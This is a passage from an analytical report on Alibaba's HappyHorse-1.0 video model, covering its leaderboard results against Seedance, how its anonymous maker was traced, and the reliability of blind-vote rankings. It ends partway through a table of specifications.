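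Another possibility is that Seedance's clips lose more of their appeal when they are silent. A clip of a person talking to the camera demonstrates speech and lip movement well, but there may be little to watch without the voice. If Seedance tends to build its clips around speech, it would do worse on the silent boards even if its pictures were just as good. Testing this would require comparing the same clips with the sound on and off, with separate results for prompts with and without dialogue.

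PixVerse's *HappyHorse 1.0 vs Seedance 2.0* reached a different result from the arena. PixVerse, which makes a competing video model, ran three prompts through both models with sound on. It found that HappyHorse's advantage grew, and judged its sound to be more cohesive. Even winning all three prompts would be weak evidence, because one of two equally good models would do so a quarter of the time. The thousands of votes on the audio boards are much better evidence.

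### Arena's ranking put Seedance first

In late April, Seedance 2.0 was ahead of HappyHorse-1.0 on Arena's leaderboards. It led by 1,460 to 1,444 in text-to-video and by 1,454 to 1,444 in image-to-video. With the image-to-video gap, Seedance would be expected to win 51% of votes between the two. Both models' results were still preliminary, so the order could easily have changed.

On 12 May, Arena (2026) scored ByteDance's Seedance at 1,457 and Alibaba's HappyHorse at 1,435, each with an interval of ±9 points. The intervals do not overlap, so Arena's voters slightly preferred Seedance. They also put both models well ahead of the rest, with Google's best entry 63 points behind HappyHorse. Arena and Artificial Analysis therefore had the same two models at the top, but in opposite order.

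Two fair rankings can disagree because they use different prompts. Wallstreetcn relayed a claim that portraits and talking heads made up more than 60% of Artificial Analysis's test clips and that HappyHorse was especially good at them, but it did not say where the figure came from. Suppose HappyHorse beats Seedance in 60% of votes on portraits and in 45% on everything else. If 60% of the prompts are portraits, HappyHorse wins 54% of all votes and comes first. If only 20% are portraits, it wins 48% and comes second, even though the models and the voters' tastes are the same.

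Sound may be the most important difference, because Arena had a single text-to-video board instead of separate ones for silent clips and clips with audio. If Arena's voters could hear the clips, Arena's results should be closer to those on Artificial Analysis's audio board than to those on its silent board.

Nine older models can be used to check this. Magic Hour's table of 6 April gives their scores on Arena and on Artificial Analysis's silent text-to-video board, and all nine were also on the audio board in June. The table below ranks them only against one another.

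| Model | Arena | Artificial Analysis, with sound | Artificial Analysis, silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Wan 2.6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Sora 2 (December) | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Seedance 1.5 pro | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| PixVerse V5.6 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Kling 2.6 Pro | 9 | 8 | 5 |

Arena's order is close to the audio board's and quite unlike the silent board's. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.87 with the audio board and 0.25 with the silent one. The clearest example is PixVerse V5.6, which was second of the nine on the silent board but near the bottom of the other two.

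Models that make no sound should also do worse on Arena, and Runway Gen-4.5 fits that pattern. It was not on Artificial Analysis's audio board in June. It was 12 points ahead of Google's Veo 3.1 on the silent board in April, but 167 points behind it on Arena.

Nine models are a small sample, and the scores come from different months, but the most likely explanation is that sound affected Arena's votes. If so, the right comparison for Arena's 16-point gap between Seedance and HappyHorse is with Artificial Analysis's audio boards, where the two models were never more than 14 points apart, rather than with HappyHorse's lead of more than 100 points without sound. The two companies' voters then hardly disagreed.

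## How the unnamed model was traced to Alibaba

HappyHorse-1.0 reached first place on the silent-video leaderboards around midnight on Tuesday 7 April, and Alibaba identified itself as the maker on Friday 10 April. In between, people online suspected at least five companies. A rumour circulating on the first day correctly named Alibaba, but a more detailed theory pointed to a startup in Beijing.

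### Clues in the name and on a website

The name was the first clue. People on X assumed that HappyHorse was Chinese because 2026 is the Year of the Horse in the Chinese zodiac and another Chinese company had tested a language model under the name Pony Alpha in February, Wallstreetcn reported on 8 April. The name also suggested Alibaba and Tencent, whose founders share the surname Ma, which means "horse". Other people guessed DeepSeek, which had once quietly released a vision model and then withdrawn it, or Xiaomi, whose founder they thought liked surprises. Xiaomi was also a reasonable guess because it had recently tested its MiMo-V2 model under the name Hunter Alpha, according to heise's *Happy Horse*.

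The name HappyHorse strongly suggested a Chinese maker but did little to show which one. A Chinese maker was already likely without the name, because Chinese companies had made the three models directly below HappyHorse on the text-to-video board.

The second clue came from a website that people took to be official. It listed Mandarin and Cantonese before English, an odd order for a global product, which also suggested a Chinese team. But in its first post on X, on 10 April, the HappyHorse team wrote that it had no website yet and that "anything you've seen out there isn't us". If that is true, someone outside the team chose the order, and people who inferred a Chinese team from it were right by chance.

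### The match with daVinci-MagiHuman

An X user called Vigo Zhao compared HappyHorse's published test figures with those of known models. The figures for visual quality, physical consistency and how well clips followed their prompts all matched those of daVinci-MagiHuman, which the Beijing startup Sand.ai and a research lab in Shanghai had released on 23 March for anyone to download. The two models also appeared to support the same languages and to share a design in which one network produces picture and sound together. Their websites had almost the same structure.

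Many people concluded that Sand.ai had improved the open model and entered it under another name to see how real users would respond before a commercial launch. On 8 April Wallstreetcn called this the most widely accepted theory among technical people and said the overlap was too large to be a coincidence.

The theory was wrong about the maker, although it had the most detailed evidence. The identical figures were already a reason for suspicion, because an improved version of a model should score better than the original. The figures would match if someone who knew nothing about HappyHorse had built a website for it using daVinci-MagiHuman's figures, languages and page layout. This is probably what happened, given that Alibaba disowned the sites, but it is not certain that Zhao's figures came from one of them.

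A match with an open model is also weak evidence of who made the new one. Even if the figures had been genuine, the match would not have ruled out Alibaba, which could have downloaded daVinci-MagiHuman and built on it as easily as Sand.ai could.

### The rumour that was right

Wallstreetcn's article of 8 April also reported a rumour that the team came from the Future Life Lab at Taobao and Tmall Group, which runs Alibaba's main Chinese shopping sites. The team's leader was said to be Zhang Di, who had earlier run the technology behind Kling at Kuaishou. Wallstreetcn presented this as speculation, but later reports named the same lab and leader. Nobody could have worked out those names from video clips, so the rumour probably started with someone who knew the team.

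A press release from the same day gave the same names but credited HappyHorse to an "independent AI research collective" led by Zhang, and said its members had left the Future Life Lab. Tullahoma News published the release as *HappyHorse-1.0 Crowned #1 Open-Source AI Video Generator* (2026). The team was still part of Alibaba, so it almost certainly did not write the release.

### From leak to confirmation

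By the morning of 9 April in New York, The Information had reported that Alibaba made the model, according to *Alibaba Debuts AI Video Model That Tops Rankings And Challenges ByteDance* (Kumaresan, 2026). The Information cited two people with knowledge of Alibaba's involvement. One of them said that the company's cloud unit was preparing to offer HappyHorse to business customers, according to OODA Loop's *Alibaba Anonymously Launches New AI Video Model*. This was much better evidence than the clues on X because the sources were in a position to know, and Alibaba did open access to companies on 27 April, as one of them had predicted.

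At 10:20 a.m. on 10 April, Yicai Global reported that its sources thought the model might be Alibaba's and that Zhang Di had led the work. The same day, a new X account called HappyHorse posted that the model was "still in the stable" and that its makers belonged to Alibaba's ATH AI Innovation Unit. ForkLog's *Alibaba's Happy Horse Tops Video Generator Rankings* reproduced the post.

The X post alone did not prove that Alibaba owned the model, because anyone can open an account and make that claim. Alibaba then confirmed to CNBC that the post was authentic, according to Invezz's *What is the HappyHorse AI model everyone is talking about?* (2026). A company spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the model was Alibaba's and was still in beta testing, according to The Star's reprint of the Bloomberg article, *Alibaba claims viral happy horse AI model in latest breakthrough* (2026). Alibaba gave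 statements to several Chinese news organizations as well, and its ownership of HappyHorse was clear by the time Caixin published its report, late in the evening in China.

### The team behind the model

Alibaba had set up Alibaba Token Hub (ATH) under its chief executive, Eddie Wu, on 16 March, less than four weeks earlier. ATH combined five units: Tongyi Lab, which develops AI models; the business that sells access to models; Qwen; Wukong; and the AI innovation unit that made HappyHorse. TechNode's *Alibaba confirms HappyHorse belongs to its ATH unit* (2026) called HappyHorse one of the first high-profile models linked to the new group.

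The group's name refers to tokens, the units of text or other data that AI models process and that customers usually pay for by volume. Sun (2026), writing two days after ATH was created, saw the group as Wu's attempt to turn AI research into a production line with billable output. In Sun's account, the Qwen team had worked more separately under its former head, Lin Junyang, and the product teams got whatever suited the lab's technical preferences. Lin had announced his resignation on 4 March.

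On 10 April, Alibaba presented HappyHorse as part of a wider project, with more products to follow. The innovation unit was exploring new ways for people to interact with AI, including through video generation, according to *Alibaba Token Hub Is Behind Viral AI Video Model HappyHorse* (Lv and Chen, 2026).

Most details about the people involved and their earlier employers came from the press. Wallstreetcn's *More Cards After HappyHorse?* (2026) cited informed sources who said that Zheng Bo led the team. Zheng joined Alibaba in 2017 and had run Taobao's search and recommendation algorithms. He had also been chief technology officer of Alimama, the company's advertising arm. His team was the former Future Life Lab, which Alibaba had moved into ATH during the reorganization. This would explain why the first rumours named Taobao and Tmall.

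Zhang Di reportedly worked under Zheng. The fullest account of his career is the column *The person who created Ke Ling has returned to Alibaba* (字母榜精选, 2026). Zhang studied computer science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and joined Alibaba in 2010, where he worked on data and machine-learning systems for advertising. He moved to Kuaishou in 2020, became a vice president and led the development of Kling. In September 2025 he joined the video site Bilibili, but he returned to Alibaba two months later as head of the Future Life Lab. The column is not reliable on every point, since it also states that Alibaba had released an open version of HappyHorse when the model was still in closed testing.

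Zhang returned in November 2025, only about five months before the model's debut, and the column emphasized that speed. But Wallstreetcn reported in April that the lab was just over a year old, so its work on video may have started before he arrived. In that case, Zhang led the project for about five months, but the model took longer to build.

| Detail | Who stated or reported it |
|---|---|
| ATH's AI innovation unit made HappyHorse | Alibaba, 10 April |
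| The model was in testing, with an API to follow | Alibaba, 10 April |
| Zheng Bo led the team | Informed sources, in Wallstreetcn, 10 April |
| The team began as the Future Life Lab | Rumour on 8 April, then Wallstreetcn |
| Zhang Di led the work on the model | Rumour on 8 April, then unnamed sources in Yicai Global |

An Alibaba announcement on 8 June supported the link to Zheng. The company was forming a new unit, Token Foundry, and Zheng was to bring HappyHorse and a second model, HappyOyster, into it, according to Yicai's *Alibaba Tightens AI Organization Further by Setting Up Token Foundry Unit*. HappyOyster had come out in April, which fits Wallstreetcn's report that Zheng's team would soon launch another model. But Yicai still described the Future Life Lab as part of Taobao and Tmall in June, whereas Wallstreetcn had placed it inside ATH two months earlier. Alibaba may have moved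 only the lab members who made HappyHorse.

### Why Alibaba had two video teams

Alibaba's Wan models came from Tongyi Lab. The company had released a new version only days before HappyHorse appeared, yet the best Wan model ranked about 20 places lower on the text-to-video board. Bloomberg noted that Alibaba had never publicly discussed having several teams working on AI creative tools in parallel. This helps to explain why outsiders did not settle on Alibaba at once, since Wan's ranking gave them no reason to expect the company to beat Seedance.

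The second team seems to have grown out of the shopping business. Online shops need product videos, but filming even a 30-second clip can require a location, a model, lighting, editing and a voice-over, so many small merchants upload a few photographs instead. A video model could turn those photographs into dozens of clips, and Taobao could measure which ones led people to buy. The column on Zhang also pointed out that AI video can exaggerate what a product does. Sellers outside China had used it to promote solar-powered fountain pumps, and a generated clip can easily show the water spraying higher than the real pump can.

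Wallstreetcn believed that Alibaba was deliberately building two complementary teams, rather than two that simply competed with each other. Tongyi would do basic research on video models, Zheng's team would work from product needs, and both would share ATH's computing power and data systems.

The dates make it less likely that Alibaba planned to have two video teams. ATH was 22 days old when HappyHorse took first place, so the team must have done most of its work while it still belonged to the shopping business. Two parts of the company had probably each started a video team. Alibaba also soon brought them together in Token Foundry, a unit announced in June that combined the Tongyi model unit with the Future Life Lab under Wu's direct supervision.

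Wallstreetcn also linked the debut to a reorganization on 8 April, when Alibaba made Tongyi a separate business unit under Zhou Jingren and created a four-member technology committee chaired by Wu. It said the shared date was hard to call a coincidence, but gave no evidence that Alibaba had chosen the day HappyHorse would appear on the leaderboard.

### Alibaba's share price that week

Alibaba's Hong Kong shares gained 6.75% on Wednesday 8 April, according to Particle News' *Alibaba Confirms HappyHorse AI Video Model Leading Blind Benchmarks*, with a peak gain of 8%. Bloomberg attributed the rise to investors who linked HappyHorse to Alibaba. Thomas Chong, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, called the model "a success" for the company in a note that week.

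But Wednesday was an unusual day for the whole market. The United States and Iran had just agreed to a two-week ceasefire, oil prices had plunged, and Hong Kong's market had reopened after three days of public holidays. The Hang Seng Index, which tracks the city's largest listed companies, closed 3.1% higher, as Zhang Shidong reported in *Stocks rise and oil slumps on US-Iran truce*. Alibaba had also started up a computing cluster with 10,000 of its own Zhenwu AI chips in southern China, according to Longport's *Alibaba Stock Jumps As Trump's Iran Ceasefire Triggers Massive Tech Rally*.

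The share prices of companies other than Alibaba give some idea of how much HappyHorse mattered. The figures below for those companies come from Trading Economics' *Hong Kong Stocks Hits Weekly Peak* (2026).

| Share or index | Rise on 8 April | Suspected of making HappyHorse? |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC (chips) | 10.2% | No |
| Meituan (food delivery) | 9.97% | No |
| Pop Mart (toys) | 7.1% | No |
| Alibaba | 6.75% | Yes |
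| Xiaomi | 5.5% | Yes |
| Tencent | 3.8% | Yes |
| Hang Seng Index | 3.1% | – |

Alibaba's shares rose more than twice as much as the index, but a toy company's shares rose slightly more. HappyHorse may have contributed to Alibaba's gain, though a rise of that size was possible that day without a video model.

The index fell 0.54% on Thursday as optimism about the ceasefire faded, according to Radiocor's *Hong Kong shares close lower on Middle East volatility* (2026). Alibaba closed 2.12% higher on Friday, the day of the confirmation. The Information had named the company the day before, so investors learned little from the confirmation.

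### Pony Alpha, and the reasons for launching unnamed

Pony Alpha, the earlier model with a horse in its name, belonged to Z.ai, a Beijing company also called Zhipu. It appeared on 6 February on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' language models. It was free and processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first day, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. Six days later, Zhipu confirmed that Pony Alpha was its new model, GLM-5 (Lv, 2026, *Zhipu's Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model*).

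Users had better clues to Pony Alpha's identity than to HappyHorse's. They could chat with Pony Alpha, and its replies to certain prompts identified it as GLM. Its writing style also resembled that of earlier GLM models, and Zhipu had already announced that GLM-5 would come out around the Chinese New Year. HappyHorse produced only video clips, and people outside Alibaba's test could see those clips but not enter their own prompts.

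Even so, many users guessed wrong. In the company's preliminary count, reported in *GLM-5* (2026), its technical paper on the model, 25% of those who guessed thought Pony Alpha was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 20% thought it came from DeepSeek and 10% thought it was a version of Grok. The remaining 45% correctly said GLM-5.

Zhipu's shares rose far more than Alibaba's. They gained 60% in two days on the rumour that Zhipu had made Pony Alpha, according to Longport, and another 29% on 12 February, when the company released GLM-5. Zhipu had been listed for only about a month, and AI models are its main business. Alibaba also has shopping sites and a cloud business, so one successful video model changes its prospects much less.

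Zhipu explained in the technical paper that leaving its name off the release "allowed us to transcend geopolitical biases". A developer who would normally avoid Chinese models might try a free one of unknown origin and judge it by its answers. This seems to have worked to some extent, since more than a third of those who guessed thought they were using an American model.

This argument is much weaker for the Video Arena, where voters choose between two unlabelled clips. They would not have known that a clip was Alibaba's even if the leaderboard had named the company, so secrecy could affect only how people reacted to the result. Wallstreetcn praised the unnamed debut for relying on the product and not the brand, but voters see named models' clips without labels too.

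Withholding Alibaba's name drew more attention to the model. People spent three days trying to identify it, whereas a new Alibaba model in first place would have been news for a day. heise suggested that Chinese developers in particular hope to get more publicity this way than from an ordinary launch, but Alibaba did not explain its reasons in its reported statements on 10 April. Unlike Zhipu and Xiaomi, Alibaba kept the name under which the model had become famous, so the attention carried over to the eventual product.

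Entering a model unnamed is also less risky. If HappyHorse had finished twentieth, Alibaba could have withdrawn or improved it without anyone writing about a failure. Other companies may have done that, which would make unnamed launches look more successful than they are, because the public only learns who made the ones that do well.

The main drawback of secrecy for Alibaba was that other people could make claims about its model. For three days, Sand.ai got much of the credit, a press release described an independent collective that did not exist, and unofficial websites claimed to offer a product that was not yet on sale. heise described HappyHorse as an open-source model that visitors could try on its website. Some of these errors continued after Alibaba came forward. The column on Zhang Di's career, with its claim about an open version, appeared three days later, on 13 April.

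## How far an anonymous win by votes can be trusted

Blind voting keeps a maker's reputation out of the result, but it does not stop a company from testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Early scores may also rest on too few votes, voters may care more about looks than accuracy, and some may vote dishonestly. Researchers have studied selective publishing and low vote counts mainly on Chatbot Arena, Arena's leaderboard for language models. Like the Video Arena, Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to blind votes, so much of what they found applies to video.

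### Testing several versions and publishing the best

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million Chatbot Arena matchups and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 matchups from the live site in early 2025 to look for unreleased models under made-up names. Meta had 27 of these in the month before it released Llama 4, Google had 10 over the whole period, and academic labs had none. Arena published results only for models that became publicly available, so a company could test many versions and release the one with the best score.

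Entering several versions and keeping the highest score helps a company even if the versions are equally good, because every score is partly luck. Suppose a company enters five identical versions and each score has a standard error of 5 points, meaning that it typically misses the model's true strength by about that much. On average, the highest of the five scores will be 1.16 standard errors, or about 6 points, above the true strength. That could put a model ahead of an equally strong rival, but it would not overcome a 60-point gap.

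Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. But a company that can discard the lower score benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

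The two sides disagreed most about the size of the advantage. In the researchers' simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions, a figure that may be left over from an earlier draft. Arena's simulation showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes.

Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains much of the difference. Arena objects that the researchers' simulation mixed luck with real differences in quality between versions. The gain depends on how widely the scores are spread, and the table below shows the average gain for two spreads, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 5 points after several thousand votes. To get the researchers' 50-point gain from 20 versions, the standard deviation has to be 27 points.

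| Versions tested | Gain with a 5-point spread | Gain with a 27-point spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 |
| 10 | 8 | 42 |
| 20 | 9 | 50 |
| 50 | 11 | 61 |

Both sides' results therefore fit the same calculation. Arena counted only the effect of luck, which fades as new votes come in. It regards real differences between versions as harmless, because a leaderboard is partly meant to help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the company then releases the version that won.

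The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the matchups and added the version that the public could download.

Luck cannot explain HappyHorse's 82-point lead over Seedance in comparisons without sound. HappyHorse's score on 8 April had an interval of ±11 points, which implies a standard error of about 5.6, so the luckiest of 50 identical versions would have gained only about 13 points. A lucky score should also fall as new votes arrive, but HappyHorse's rose from 1,333 to 1,387 in the first days. On the audio boards, the two models were never more than 14 points apart in April, so choosing the luckiest of a few versions could have decided the order.

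Alibaba may also have tested several versions that really differed, which is harder to rule out. *Happy Horse 1.0* lists only one HappyHorse model in the top five for text-to-video without sound on 8 April, but a second version could have ranked lower, or Alibaba could have tested it without a public listing. Picking the luckier of two equally good versions would have gained only about 3 points. A large part of the lead could have come from selection, though, if Alibaba chose the best of many different versions. Voters would still have preferred the winning version, so customers mainly need to know whether Alibaba later sold the same one.

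Artificial Analysis reserves the right to decide how many variants of a model it lists, but its methodology doesn't limit how many a company can test before release. Singh and colleagues wanted Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time. Arena instead promised that if a company tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. The new votes correct for a lucky score, but outsiders still cannot see the scores of the rejected versions.

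Companies can also train their models on data from the arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data. When the researchers increased the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show that human voters would like the model more. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its results correlate closely with Chatbot Arena's.

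A video company could do something similar, because Artificial Analysis generates clips through the maker's API, which sends the test prompts to the maker's servers. The company could then train its model on similar prompts and raise its score more than its general quality. Artificial Analysis regularly replaces some prompts, which makes such training less useful. There is no evidence that Alibaba did this.

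### Scores based on few votes

The day after HappyHorse's debut, Dora warned that new models' scores are more volatile than those of established ones. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the University of Michigan's advice on leaderboards, gives a reason to be cautious. It compared Bradley-Terry with three other ranking methods on two sets of human votes. One, from Chatbot Arena, had 244,978 matchups between 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 matches per model. The other had 2,858 matchups between 11 models, with about 500 matches per model.

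They fitted each method to three-quarters of the votes and used it to predict the rest. With evenly distributed matches, all four methods did about equally well. On the uneven Chatbot Arena data, Bradley-Terry scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect, behind Elo at 0.90 and Glicko at 0.88. Glicko also tracks how uncertain each score is and changes ratings more cautiously when there is little evidence. But Bradley-Terry was the best at keeping models in a consistent order. When voters preferred A to B and B to C, its ranking kept that order 77% of the time, compared with 68% for Elo.

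The researchers concluded that Bradley-Terry can overrate a new model that has played few matches and won most of them. "You need many, many games to know what the truth is," one of them, Jason Mars, told the University of Michigan. But their main example of an overrated model, GPT-4 Turbo, had more than 16,000 wins and losses, so it is much stronger evidence about models that win very often than about models with few votes.

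HappyHorse's situation was less extreme in both respects. The top five models on 8 April had between 4,776 and 8,130 votes each, a less than twofold difference, compared with more than thirtyfold between the most-tested and least-tested models on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo had won about 76% of its matches that did not end in a tie, while HappyHorse's expected win rate was only about 70% even against the model in nineteenth place.

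Dora was right that the score would move. The mid-April score that Cutout.Pro listed was 21 points above the top of the 8 April confidence interval, so the interval covered only part of the uncertainty. HappyHorse's early score turned out to be too low, but another new model's could be too high.

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Arena still marked the early scores of some new models as "preliminary" in September 2026. IT之家 also treated gaps within the margin of error as ties. Artificial Analysis requires a minimum number of votes before it lists a model.

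Even a large number of votes does not make a ranking much more reliable when two models are nearly tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) looked for the votes whose removal would change a ranking the most. In one Chatbot Arena dataset, removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. In another dataset of 3,355 votes, it took 92. These are worst cases, since the researchers chose exactly which votes to remove.

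The same test can be roughly applied to HappyHorse. Under Bradley-Terry, an 82-point lead multiplies a model's odds of winning by 1.6. Someone would have to remove about 38% of HappyHorse's wins to cancel that lead, assuming they removed only wins and kept its mix of opponents the same. The table shows this percentage for other leads from April.

| Lead | Share of the leader's wins to remove |
|---|---|
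| 1 point | 0.6% |
| 12 points | 7% |
| 60 points | 29% |
| 82 points | 38% |

A few unusual votes could therefore have changed the order on the image-to-video board with sound, where the gap was often a single point, but they could not have removed HappyHorse's lead in text-to-video without sound.

### Looks, accuracy and usefulness

The Video Arena records which clip people prefer overall, so its main score cannot separate how good a clip looks from how accurate it is. If a glass falls off a table and lands without a sound or a bounce, some voters will mind, while others will notice only the lighting.

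Which video people prefer depends on what they are asked to judge. *Proprio* (2026) describes a method for making generated video more physically plausible. Volunteers compared its clips with others and judged physics and visual quality separately. They preferred Proprio's clips for physics in 66% of text-to-video comparisons and 68% of image-to-video ones. For visual quality, they preferred them in only 55% of text-to-video comparisons, and most had no preference in image-to-video. A model could be clearly better at physics and still gain little from voters who care mostly about looks.

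The study found no preference when both clips began with the same picture, which fits HappyHorse's smaller lead in image-to-video. This is weak evidence, though, because the study compared closely related clips, while the Video Arena compares models from different companies.

People can notice physical errors if they look for them. In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (2026), 21 volunteers each judged 21 pairs of clips without knowing which model had made them. The researchers chose pairs with a large measured difference in physical error, then asked which clip looked more physically plausible and told the volunteers to focus on motion, not sharpness. The volunteers strongly preferred models that generated frames in order, one by one or in blocks, over one that generated them all together, which agreed with the measurements. The study does not show whether people notice smaller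 errors, or whether they would vote based on physics if nobody mentioned it.

One solution is to ask several questions about each clip. For *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), eight people rated 195 videos from 1 to 5 on whether the right objects appeared, whether the right actions happened, whether the physics was plausible and how well the video matched the prompt overall. Their ratings agreed closely, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so people can judge these qualities separately and fairly consistently. Artificial Analysis' later hints and category rankings partly address the problem, but the surviving April scores measure only overall preference, so they cannot show whether HappyHorse was more accurate than Seedance or just more attractive.

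Usefulness also depends on whether a model produces a clip at all. A vote in the Video Arena needs two finished clips, while the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE gives a model zero for any task it cannot complete. In SuperCLUE's image-to-video ranking of 23 October, MiniMax H3 came first with 71.46 points and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 scored 64.63, according to 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026). Seedance lost points because of its limits on real people, clip length or content. The limit on real people would matter to a shop that wants to animate photographs of its staff, even if Seedance's finished clips were better.

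Comparisons of short clips miss other problems that arise in longer videos. A one-minute advertisement might need six ten-second clips with the same actor, clothes and room. If each clip has an independent 80% chance of being usable, all six will be usable on the first attempt only 26% of the time. At 90%, the figure is 53%. Elo scores do not measure these chances, because they only compare models with one another. The better of two clips might still be unusable, and a company could spend more time on repeated attempts than it saves by using the top-ranked model.

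HappyHorse's April lead is therefore good evidence that voters liked its short silent clips, but much weaker evidence of its value for a long film or a product video in which every detail must be correct.

### Dishonest votes

Blind voting works only if voters cannot tell which model made a clip, or do not care. Someone with an interest in the result might recognize a model's style and vote for it regardless of quality. Artificial Analysis now counts only the votes of people it has screened, but it is unclear whether it did so in April.

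HappyHorse's lead is so large that false votes are unlikely to explain it. If HappyHorse and Seedance were really equal on 8 April, about 38% of HappyHorse's wins would have to be false to produce the 82-point gap. That means more than 1,100 false votes if HappyHorse won between 60% and 70% of its 5,062 votes. A small group could cast enough false votes to create a gap of a few points.

Arena's results are further evidence against large-scale manipulation. Its voters put HappyHorse slightly behind Seedance but far ahead of Google's best model. Someone would have had to manipulate two companies' leaderboards to fake both high rankings. There is no evidence of false votes for HappyHorse on either leaderboard.

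### What hiding the maker's name changes

Voters see all clips without labels, so HappyHorse's anonymity did not make its win more reliable than Seedance's earlier one, but it may have helped a little against organized voting. Before 10 April, Alibaba's fans and rivals could not be sure that HappyHorse was Alibaba's model, so they had less reason to vote for or against it. Alibaba's employees, however, could have known.

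There is no sign in the scores that the company's name affected voters. In text-to-video without sound, HappyHorse gained 41 points between its first reported score and 10 April, when Alibaba said the model was its own, and another 15 by late April. Seedance's score hardly changed. If many people had started voting for HappyHorse because Alibaba made it, its score would probably have risen faster after the announcement, not more slowly.

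Anonymity also makes it harder to see how a company selected its model, since the company could enter three models under unrelated names and claim only the winner. To address this, Artificial Analysis could state how many versions the same company had tested, without naming the company.

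## How the model makes picture and sound, and what is documented

HappyHorse-1.0 generates picture and sound together, but Alibaba has published almost nothing about how. The closest thing to an official description is 允中's (2026) *阿里视频模型 HappyHorse 开启灰测，悟空已率先接入*, a launch article on the Chinese technology site QbitAI. According to 允中, the model has a "native multimodal architecture" and generates audio and video jointly. It can work from text, a starting image or several reference images, and can also edit existing video. Clips can contain several shots and last up to 15 seconds. The model reaches 1080p through super-resolution, first making a smaller picture and then adding detail.

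"Native multimodal" usually means that developers trained one model on several kinds of data from the start, instead of joining separate models later. The phrase doesn't specify the model's size, its training data or how picture and sound interact inside it.

Alibaba's other statements contain even less detail. Its confirmation on 10 April did not describe the design. When the API opened, Alibaba Cloud advertised "one unified workflow" on X, which describes the service rather than the network behind it. The June announcement of HappyHorse 1.1 listed improvements without explaining how they were made.

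Alibaba does not appear to have published a technical report either. *MSAVBench* (2026), a May benchmark for clips with several shots and sound, cites a HappyHorse website instead. *DualCast* (2026), a November paper on generating shopping videos, cites Alibaba Cloud's developer instructions. It also cites research papers on SkyReels V4 and Kling's Omni model, so the researchers would probably have cited one on HappyHorse if they had found it.

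### Reference images and editing

The instructions for developers do show what the model can do. Alibaba Cloud's *HappyHorse reference-to-video API reference* (2026) covers clips based on one to nine pictures. The pictures show the model what particular people or things look like, and the user refers to them in the prompt as "character1", "character2" and so on. Unlike in image-to-video, none of the pictures has to be the first frame.

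A "character" can also be an object. In Alibaba Cloud's example, the three pictures are of a woman, a folding fan and a pair of earrings. The prompt specifies a side view, then a low angle, then a close-up within five seconds. The model has to keep the woman's face, the fan and the earrings the same while the view changes. An online shop needs the same consistency to show its own product from several sides.

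To edit a video, the user supplies the video, a written instruction and up to five reference images. Alibaba Cloud's *HappyHorse video editing API reference* (2026) gives the example of dressing a horse-headed character in a striped sweater shown in a photograph. The stripes have to bend with the character's body, and the rest of the video should stay the same. The model can also change the style of a whole video. Alibaba Cloud does not explain what happens to the original soundtrack, which would matter if an edit replaced someone who was speaking.

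Machine Heart's *Testing Alibaba’s HappyHorse 1.0* described generation and editing as parts of a single native multimodal model. It found strong scene understanding in its own examples, but also small faults such as garbled text. Alibaba Cloud's API has separate model names for text-to-video, reference-to-video and editing. The documentation does not specify whether these are three differently trained versions or three names for one network.

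The file names of the sample video and sweater picture include "Wan", probably because Alibaba Cloud reused the files from its instructions for the Wan models. The names are not evidence that HappyHorse is built on Wan.

### The specifications that spread online

A much more detailed description of HappyHorse has circulated since April. According to it, the model has 15 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a network's behaviour) arranged in 40 layers. The model reportedly needs only 8 denoising steps, matches lip movements to speech in seven languages and produces a 1080p clip in 38 seconds on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

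All of these details appear in *Speed by Simplicity* (2026), the paper on daVinci-MagiHuman by Sand.ai and the Shanghai lab SII-GAIR. This open model resembles HappyHorse, which led many people to suspect in April that Sand.ai had made HappyHorse. The paper does not mention HappyHorse, and its authors do not include Zhang Di or Zheng Bo, the reported leaders of the HappyHorse team.

Companies that sell access to HappyHorse have repeated the details as if they described Alibaba's model. One of them, fal, which hosts image and video models for developers, included several of the details in its press release of 27 April (fal, 2026). The table also draws on the websites of two other providers, Segmind and Hedra.

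| Detail in the daVinci-MagiHuman paper | Who gives it for HappyHorse |
|---|---|
| 15 billion parameters | fal, Hedra |
| 40 layers | fal, Hedra |
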